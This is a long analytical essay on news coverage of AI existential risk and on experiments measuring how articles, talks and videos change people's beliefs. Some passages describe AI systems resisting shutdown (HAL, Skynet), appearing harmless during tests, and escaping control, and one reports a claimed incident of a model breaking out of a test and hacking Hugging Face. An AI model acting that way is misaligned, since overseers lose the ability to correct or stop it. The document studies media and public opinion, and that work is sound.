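*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students read each article in full and coded it for 40 features. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Nine out of ten articles were mainly about the present, and only five articles were entirely about the future. The most common complaint, found in just over half the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared except in articles criticizing it as hype. The study is good evidence that these three leading newspapers were sober about AI shortly before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how they covered AI afterwards.

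Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it. They used software to tag every sentence about AI with its semantic frames, which are the kinds of situation that its words evoke. The word "warn", for example, evokes a situation with a speaker, an audience and something to be warned about. A semantic frame is a narrower idea than a news frame.

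The share of articles containing at least one frame linked to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise may have occurred only because articles mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times instead of 8.8, which left more places for a word like "risk" to appear. But frames linked to danger also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, which longer discussions of AI cannot explain. Frames of warning became three times as common.

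Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. The share presenting AI itself as the source of the danger roughly doubled, from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% and from 16% to 30.5%. Some of those sentences were presumably about extinction, but a vague remark about "the dangers of AI" could refer to many other things. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The second period therefore includes the call for a six-month pause and Hinton's departure from Google, when warnings were unusually newsworthy, but none of the calmer months that followed.

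Headlines give a different picture from full articles. Roe and Perkins (2023) analysed 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023 and found a good deal of emphasis on danger. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), from the University of Málaga, uses European and American headlines to build an index of AI anxiety. Headlines are a sensible way to study what people see as they scroll past, but they are a poor guide to the content of full articles because qualifications usually come lower down, as they did in many reports of Hubinger's estimate.

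The choice of outlets and articles can largely determine what a study finds. In the sample that Vicsek and her colleagues used, benefits dominated in 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles but only 29% of the Washington Post's. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) is based on 498 articles, 47% of them positive and 32% neutral. All of them were about AI in Danish companies, so reporters had little reason to mention extinction. For a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova selected British articles that present AI as an existential risk. That method can show how such articles borrow from science fiction, but not how common the articles are.

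Finally, researchers categorize risks differently. A sentence about deepfake fraud counts as a danger for Ryazanov and colleagues, a societal risk in the 27-country study and misuse by malicious actors in the six-country study. The last two studies have the same authors and overlapping articles, yet existential risk appears in 7% of the articles about harm in one, while a broader category that includes it accounts for 20% of the American articles in the other. Treating the 20% figure as a measure of extinction coverage would greatly exaggerate that coverage, because the category also includes faulty software. GPT-4o sorted the articles much more reliably in the study with the 20% figure, with a score of 0.90, but the broader category is less useful here.

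The most recent figures come from CARMA, a commercial firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. AI as an existential threat was one of the 16 story lines the firm tracked, but it did not make the top four, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. The firm writes for people in public relations and may look harder for stories about productivity than an academic would. Still, its results are consistent with the others. Coverage was becoming more negative before Coxon resigned, mainly because of crime, misinformation, war and jobs.

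### The weight of companies as sources

A reporter who writes about a new AI product usually needs to talk to the company that made it. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, people who worked for companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, while activists appeared in eight.

Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 46% of those that also quoted other people and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. People with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems, since scientists seeking grants may be as enthusiastic as people selling a product.

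The subject of an article may explain both its optimism and its choice of sources, so the sources did not necessarily produce the optimism. A report on a new medical scanner is likely to be favourable and to quote the engineers who built it, whereas a report on police surveillance is likely to be critical and to quote other people. Journalists also did not always adopt their sources' views. In the New York Times, 38% of articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, because the reporters supplied the criticism themselves. The figure was 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

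Companies have remained prominent. According to a chart in the CARMA report, chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators on AI in the first half of 2026 and other senior executives 25%, compared with 14% for academics. The exact split is doubtful, because the accompanying text puts chief executives alone at almost half. Elon Musk and Sam Altman received more attention than any other business leaders. *AI hype in journalism* describes an earlier shift toward company sources. Stories about automation used to quote government officials, but reporters turned to technology executives once they began to call the subject "AI".

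Journalists rely on a small group of AI researchers. Ryazanov and colleagues summarize a 2019 study by Brennen and colleagues that covered 30 years of British and American news. The ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to AI scholars, and journalists favoured those who worked in industry over those at universities.

Because reporters depend on AI companies as sources, routine coverage seldom reaches the second step of Bostrom's argument. Executives promoting a product have little reason to discuss what goals a much more powerful system might have. When extinction does become news, reporters turn to the same companies because their staff have seen models that outsiders have not. Some critics suspect that the companies' warnings about extinction also help their business. Former employees tend to speak less favorably of the companies. Vicsek and her colleagues found 32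 articles with a former employee among the sources, and costs dominated in 56% of them.

### Robots, bombs and races

João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined how the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. They concluded that these newspapers had hyped AI less than critics often assume. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they instead call the coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over an unstoppable technology with unforeseeable effects. Journalists also take part, because they help decide what the struggle is about. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

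Comparing AI to nuclear weapons or climate change saves a reporter a lot of explanation, because readers already know something about those risks. But some of what they know does not apply to AI, and they may assume that it does.

The most familiar comparison for AI is with the robots of science fiction. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling asked 25 academics in the summer of 2020 which stories dominated public discussion of AI. The academics most often named *The Terminator*, followed by HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The study recorded what these experts thought people were hearing and did not count what the media said.

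The Terminator films support the first step of the argument, that machines can become extremely capable, but they distort the second. Their robots set out to exterminate people, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker has no feelings about people and would treat a mountain the same way. Someone who thinks the danger is hatred can dismiss it by correctly pointing out that nobody is building machines that hate. The films illustrate the third step, resisting shutdown, better than their reputation suggests. In the second film, the military network Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off, though a picture of a metal skull with red eyes doesn't show this. The films also give humanity an enemy with a body, which soldiers can fight and sometimes beat, so the fourth step becomes a war that people might win.

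HAL is a much closer match. A scientist Chubb and colleagues interviewed pointed out that HAL ranks the mission's success above the crew's lives, which a software engineer would call a specification error. HAL bears the astronauts no ill will but starts killing them when they plan to disconnect it. The story covers the second and third steps in a way anyone can follow. Only the fourth is missing, because a surviving astronaut climbs into the machine and shuts it down by hand.

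Reporters seldom write as though AI had feelings. Nguyen and Wischnewski searched the articles in their collection that were mainly about language models for sentences that treated the model as having a mind. They found such sentences, for example a claim that a chatbot "thinks", in 8.8% of these articles, but none that gave a model emotions. The image of the hateful robot may persist mainly in films and in the pictures beside articles, which the researchers did not code.

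The experts interviewed wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, in hospitals, farms or sorting offices, and fewer about salvation or doom. Vicsek and her colleagues found that three American newspapers were full of stories about ordinary uses a year later. The experts' examples came largely from films, so they may have been judging popular culture more than the press. Almost all of them also thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can. That judgement has held up poorly, so their view of which stories were realistic is a weaker guide now than it was in 2020.

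Nuclear weapons are a natural comparison for conveying the scale of the danger from AI. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls nuclear war the template for popular fears of extinction by technology. The comparison supports part of the fourth step, because a full-scale nuclear war might leave no chance to learn from the mistake. It also suggests treaties with inspections, a remedy that people have tried before.

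Comparing AI to a nuclear bomb leaves out the second and third steps of Bostrom's argument, because a bomb has no goals. It does not acquire resources, pretend to be harmless during tests or resist being dismantled, so the danger seems to lie entirely with whoever gives the order to use it. A government that thinks of AI this way may conclude that owning the most powerful system will keep it safe, but in Bostrom's argument the owner is among the first people at risk. Readers may also conclude from the comparison that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear war. The 2023 statement said only that the two deserve to be priorities together, but within two weeks the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said its signatories had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war.

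The economist Amar Bhidé rejects the comparison in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, arguing that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as telephones and vaccines did. His argument challenges the sudden transition in the fourth step. If he is right about the pace, people will have more time to correct mistakes, but AI might still pursue aims of its own, which telephones could not. And the accumulative catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes requires slow change.

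The comparison with climate change suits her version of the risk far better than Bostrom's. Both involve many people each acting reasonably, damage that builds up over decades, and costs that fall on later generations, which is part of the fifth step. The comparison is misleading on the fourth step, because a country that misses its emissions target can tighten its policy the following year, while a superintelligence that had escaped control would allow no such adjustment. Scientists can also measure carbon dioxide and temperatures, but there are no comparable measurements of the aims of a machine that nobody has built.

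Stories that mention both AI and climate change are much rarer in the wider press than in the three newspapers of the Manchester study. They made up only about 0.05% of the stories in Simon's search. If the two subjects were unrelated, about 0.2% of stories (10% × 2%) would mention both by chance, four times as many. Some of the stories that did mention both must have been about the electricity that data centres use, so comparisons between the two risks were even rarer.

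When coverage compares AI risk to climate change, it can make people distrust the warnings about AI as easily as it can make them concerned. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes how the investor Peter Thiel treats warnings about advanced AI and about the climate as both leading to global tyranny. Someone who already thinks climate scientists exaggerate to justify regulation has the same reason to ignore Hinton's warnings about AI.

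The race between nations has become more prominent than any of these. The AI arms race was the fourth most common story line in Sanchis's figures for early 2026, and competition between the United States and China made up 41% of the geopolitical conflicts mentioned in AI coverage. These stories assume the first step, since a race implies that the goal can be reached, and they include the rivals from the fourth step.

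Most stories about an AI race with China treat coming second as the disaster and assume that the leading country will control whatever it builds. That assumption is doubtful if nobody knows how to give a superintelligence good aims. Reaching it first would then only decide whose laboratory loses control of it, and each side's rush makes that loss more likely by leaving less time for tests. The same fact about China can therefore support speeding up or slowing down, depending on whether the reporter mentions the problem of control.

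Reporters often present disagreement about existential risk as a contest between doomsayers and optimists. This framing replaces the steps in the argument for existential risk with temperaments. A person might believe that superintelligence is possible, doubt that most goals lead a machine to seek power, and still worry about a small group using AI to rule everyone else. Neither label describes that combination of views. The religious language on both sides makes the problem worse. Perry World House compares Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium to the force that, in Christian tradition, holds back the end of the world, and notes that Thiel calls would-be regulators the antichrist. The parallel has no bearing on whether either man is right.

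The two camps in such stories often both assume that AI is coming whatever anyone does, an assumption Magalhães and Smit found in all three of the newspapers they studied. Magalhães thinks that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by writing this way, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist. In his first step, Bostrom claims only that people can build superintelligence. Journalists who turn this into a prediction that people will build it rule out leaving it unbuilt, which is what Yudkowsky has been asking for.

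## What one talk, video or article does to a person's beliefs

To find out whether coverage of existential risk changes people's minds, researchers have to ask them what they believe after they read or watch it. They then have to compare those answers with what the same people said beforehand or with the answers of people who saw something else.

Several researchers have tested how media coverage changes people's beliefs about AI risk, mostly by showing a few hundred volunteers a short article or video. On average, people give an AI catastrophe a higher probability afterwards than before, usually by one to eleven percentage points. The most quotable changes come from the studies with the weakest designs, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

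### Asking the same people twice

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023) covers ten online surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch. The Observatory is a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks. Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then answered again. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

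Videos raised the estimates by about 4.8 points more than articles did, a large gap given that the average rise was 6.8 points. But the Observatory used different material for the videos and the articles. The videos featured celebrities such as Elon Musk and the YouTuber PewDiePie, while the articles came from outlets such as Vox, Salon and the Washington Post, so the speakers' fame could explain the gap. A CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warning did especially well. One reader of the summary credited Hawking's reputation and another credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat, who appears in the segment, and the data fit both explanations.

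The Observatory also asked people, before and after, to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. On average, 40% of participants either added AI to their list afterwards or ranked it higher. The question is close to a memory test, because AI is fresh in the mind of anyone who has just watched a video about it ending humanity.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. Before seeing anything, 12.3% of people named AI, compared with 6.9% in the first round in December 2022. That is an increase of 78%, not the 178% the Observatory reports. Yudkowsky's essay in Time raised the mean estimate the most, by 11 points. Interviews on CNN and CNBC raised it by 9. Another Time essay, which the Observatory's director co-wrote, raised it by only about 4, as did a Fox News article.

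The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. After reading the Economist, 52% of people added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with about 30% for each of two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, while fewer than two thirds had any in Fox. The idea is plausible, but groups of 50 are too small to test it. Even if two items were equally persuasive, the results from groups of that size would differ by more than about 19 points one time in twenty. Seven groups make 21 pairs, so chance alone should produce about one gap that large. The gaps between the Economist and the Fox items were only slightly larger, at about 22 points.

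Both rounds recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. A commenter on the first summary warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such a sample would probably distrust Fox, and conservatives might have reacted to the same items in the opposite way.

### An evening at Harvard

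On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

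The main question was closer to Bostrom's definition than most. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The difference comes from the way people answered. They chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares then counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so that 40–60% became 50% and 60–80% became 70%. The median is the answer of the 45th person when all 89 stand in order from lowest to highest. It can take only seven values, so it cannot rise slightly from 50%. It stays there until the 45th person is someone who chose 60–80%, and then it leaps by 20 points. In the extreme case, one person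 changing their answer could cause the leap, and the mean would rise by only

20 points ÷ 89 people ≈ 0.2 points.

The typical answer rose by 20 points after the event, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before. Another 29, about a third of the audience, gave a higher answer, and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rise was 6.4 points, or about 570 points in total. If the six each dropped by one range, which is between 10 and 20 points, the 29 must have risen by about 22 to 24 points on average, or slightly more than one range.

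The ranges also hide some changes and exaggerate others. Someone who went from 59% to 61% counts as having risen 20 points, while someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
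| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and moved up.)

Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so someone who had just changed their mind may have concluded that they had known very little before. That alone would produce some of the pattern. There were also too few experts to support a strong conclusion. Even if a quarter of all such experts would have moved up, about one in eighteen groups of ten would contain none who did.

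Kestin and Soares say that the rise among people who had heard a little is 512 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis than under chance. Nine people moved, all upwards, and the probability of that is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512, if each was equally likely to move up or down. This is good evidence that something pushed people upwards, but it doesn't show what.

The talk's argument is one possible explanation for the change in answers, but there are others. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and he runs an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. After an hour of listening to him, people knew which answer he hoped for, although they answered anonymously. They had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with *Everyone Dies* in its title. Their mean estimate before he spoke was 50.5%, whereas AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in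 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Forty people answered only the first time, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been quicker to leave. The study also had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a different talk and answered the same questions an hour apart.

Even so, the format was fairer than most, since Kestin raised objections with Soares in front of the audience. The audience already took the risk seriously, and after an hour of argument, 54 out of 89 people had not changed their views.

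### Adding the objections

People who read about existential risk outside a study will eventually encounter opposing arguments, and *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) gives a rough idea of what happens when they do. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one short argument for the risk, and estimated it again.

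In the opening round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* uses the same layout. Under the argument that people will build highly capable AIs with bad goals, for instance, it lists the counterargument that it is unclear whether AIs will tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 people in the opening round, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

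AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments and polled 500 people. This time 20% went up, 15% went down and 65% stayed the same, and the mean rose by about 1.3 points. This rise could be due to chance. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly one time in fourteen.

The reversal is harder to attribute to luck, because a coin would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 only about one time in eighty. But AI Impacts compared different rounds of a small poll and did not randomly assign people to see the objections. The objections also came last. At Harvard, where Soares could answer each one, estimates went up. A commenter proposed following every counterargument with a reply, which might reverse the result again or might cancel out the effect of speaking last.

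AI Impacts also found that the answer format affected people's estimates. People changed their estimates more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. A move from 22% to 24% on a slider may therefore not reflect a change of mind. People gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable.

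These results suggest that the findings of a pilot study by Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI risk, are much too favorable. Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts, which took about three minutes, and then asked how this had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, but 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives, and nobody had stated their concern beforehand. AI Impacts asked about probability, not concern, so the two figures measure different things. Still, when it checked whether people's estimates had changed, only 20% had gone up.

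### Comparing readers with people who read something else

Randomly assigning people to different material solves several of these problems. If the groups are alike at the start and answer the same questions, a difference at the end must come from either the material or chance, and chance is a less likely explanation in a large sample.

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested how a single news article affects people's views of AI. They recruited about 3,000 Americans and published the results in *Science Communication* in 2025. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve medicine, jobs, public safety and schools. Another group read an equally long article on how AI would harm those same areas, and a control group read nothing more. Participants answered all the questions on scales from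 1 to 7.

Compared with the control group, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points. It also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, and made people slightly more inclined to think that science in general creates new problems. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points and support for development by 0.24, but had no detectable effect on views of regulation.

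A shift of 0.8 on a seven-point scale is large for one page of text, but two features of the design may have inflated it. Each article combined several arguments for the same position. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. That makes sense for measuring the effect of reading, but nobody in the control group could be removed this way, so the groups may no longer have been alike. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the others.

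The negative article concerned errors, surveillance and children who never learn to write, so the experiment shows that alarming news about AI changes opinions but provides little evidence about existential risk in particular. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), tested a one-sentence warning that AI might "spell the end of humanity". Of the participants who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, which made no difference. Such pictures beside news articles may do less harm than critics fear, at least to people's support for the technology.

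The study that best matches this question is Johanna's master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic AI. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe by being misused or getting out of control. One focused only on the danger, one stressed promising work on safety, and one moved from fear to hope.

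The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, which limited its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Johanna thinks hope helped because readers of that article were more confident that regulation would work.

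There was only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain why their effects differed. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The comparison with the control group is sounder and is the best evidence here that an article about existential risk can raise a reader's estimate of that risk.

In an experiment for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans between January and May and gave 97 of them a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published texts on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. The readers, who had to pass a comprehension test, became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their answers on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed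 than if they had not.

The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. This belief is the closest to the argument for existential risk, so a packet about doom should have changed it most. The method may be the reason, because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the packet to avoid repetition, and a change in the answers could come from the change in statements. The same problem affects the result on safety testing. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions, so comparing the two groups would show how much of the change came from the packet.

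Those 718 people took part in the main experiment, which tested the effect of wording. About half read descriptions of AI in human-like language, and the rest read the same content in plainer terms. For example, some of those reading about language models were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others were told that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made almost no difference to people's views. In one sitting, the content of a text seems to matter much more than whether it describes AI in human-like language, though critics of such language may still be right about its effect over years.

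In another randomised experiment, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), also a randomised experiment, examines which messages might get people to act.

### Who moves, and what moves them

Newcomers have good reason to change their beliefs more than other people do. Suppose a reader's estimate of the probability of extinction by AI rises from 13.5% to 20.3% after one article, as the average participant's did in the Observatory's first round. The odds rise from about 0.156 to 0.255, so the reader has treated the article as about 1.6 times as likely to appear if AI will destroy humanity as if it won't. That may be reasonable for someone who had no idea that Stephen Hawking or any other scientist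 was worried. Someone who already knew learns almost nothing from another article that says so, and should barely change their estimate.

This would explain the Harvard pattern, but not why AI researchers' opinions are so hard to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people responded to Aschenbrenner's vivid warning much as they did to the news article.

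Part of Bostrom's argument was new to most of these experts, since 63% knew at most the name of its third step, instrumental convergence. Field thinks each expert already had a settled view of AI, either as a tool that people control or as an agent that people may not control, and fitted new material into that view. One expert complained of "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field's explanation may be right, but only 87 people finished the survey, or about 22 for each reading, and a modest change could easily go undetected in groups that small.

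Of the arguments AI Impacts tried on the public, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of the risk. A commenter suggested this was because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while respondents' own estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so many people would have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people registered their reactions to a script as they heard it. In July 2026, the script supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the writers replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of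 the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer struck them as far-fetched.

A real incident may well persuade people whom a chief executive can't. But the August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it described AI as dehumanizing rather than as making people stupid. The groups were small and made up of different people, and there was no control group, so Engagious can't tell how much the incident contributed.

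Respondents may also be giving the answers they think the researcher wants. The risk is greatest when people answer the same question twice within minutes, with only an alarming video in between. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested this worry and found it somewhat overblown for online surveys. They told some participants what the researchers expected to find, and the participants' answers hardly changed. A lecture hall with the speaker still on stage is a different setting, so the worry applies more to the Harvard audience than to the Prolific participants.

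### How long the change lasts

None of these researchers went back to their participants a week or a month later. Field lists the missing follow-up as a limitation, as do Hou and colleagues. The Observatory wrote that about half of such effects usually persist, but it took that figure from other research.

Researchers on other subjects have measured people's opinions weeks after showing them a video or article. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment in which some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for immigration, and others talked to a chatbot that made the same case. Participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had thousands of people read newspaper opinion pieces on subjects such as climate change and taxes. After a month, the readers'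 views still differed from those of a control group.

So an article about existential risk may well have a lasting effect, though there are reasons to expect a smaller one than in Coppock's experiment. A view on taxes fits into political opinions that a person already has and uses, whereas a probability of extinction has little connection to most people's daily lives. Readers may also soon come across cheerful articles about AI in business, which are much more common. Or they may see another warning, and repeated exposure could build up an effect that no single session would reveal. A researcher could test for this by sending the same people one article a week for two months and questioning them in the third, which would cost more than any of the surveys above but is not difficult.

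### A higher number and a better understanding

The researchers generally treat a rise in people's estimates as success, and the Observatory calls it an increase in awareness. But nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell whether a person who moves from 13.5% to 20.3% has come closer to it. Some of the people who lowered their estimates may have reasoned better than those who raised them. For example, a reader who starts at 11% and lowers their estimate after learning that experts put the risk at about 5% has understood the text.

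To test its respondents, AI Impacts presented ten real arguments for existential risk alongside an irrelevant one, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated the irrelevant argument the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates of the risk, so they were not answering entirely at random, but their ratings are poor evidence that they had followed the reasoning. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

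The Observatory similarly found that a Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns over AI raised the mean estimate by about 8 points, as much as the Economist article did. If the video showed the exchange about Yudkowsky's prediction, viewers heard none of the reasons for that prediction.

Greater confidence is also an unreliable sign that people have genuinely updated their beliefs. At Harvard, the people who had known only a little beforehand gained the most confidence in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign of genuine updating, but an hour with a fluent speaker could equally have made a hard question feel easier than it is.

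In the August focus groups, people who had just heard about the Hugging Face incident became more worried and began to mention *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which lorries come to life and kill people. Some of them may have been worried about machines that hate us. Asking for their probability of extinction might not reveal this, because someone who understood the argument could give the same number. A researcher could instead ask why an AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. Someone who answers that it can't finish its task once it is off has grasped the third step of the argument, while someone who answers that it wants revenge has not.

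## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

An article that makes people more worried about extinction could also make them less worried about harm AI is already doing. In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes their comparison of the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and their claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

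Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscience to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, with no ability to reason. That judgement now looks wrong, but the harms they list are no less serious if the software can reason.

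Critics made the charge again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. The science writer Philip Ball titled an article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

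The claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, known as the distraction hypothesis, may mean that readers worry less about those harms, that newsrooms cover them less, or that lawmakers do less about them. Any one of these could be true without the others. An experiment on readers can test the first, but not the effect on news coverage or legislation.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

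BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) explains why readers might lose interest in present harms. Misinformation and lost privacy seem trivial compared with extinction, so anyone who expects a robot apocalypse would seem to have little reason to worry about a biased algorithm.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the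 style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Not every experiment included every question. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

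| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines clearly made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make it seem less capable of causing present harms, and in February they made it seem slightly more capable of causing them.

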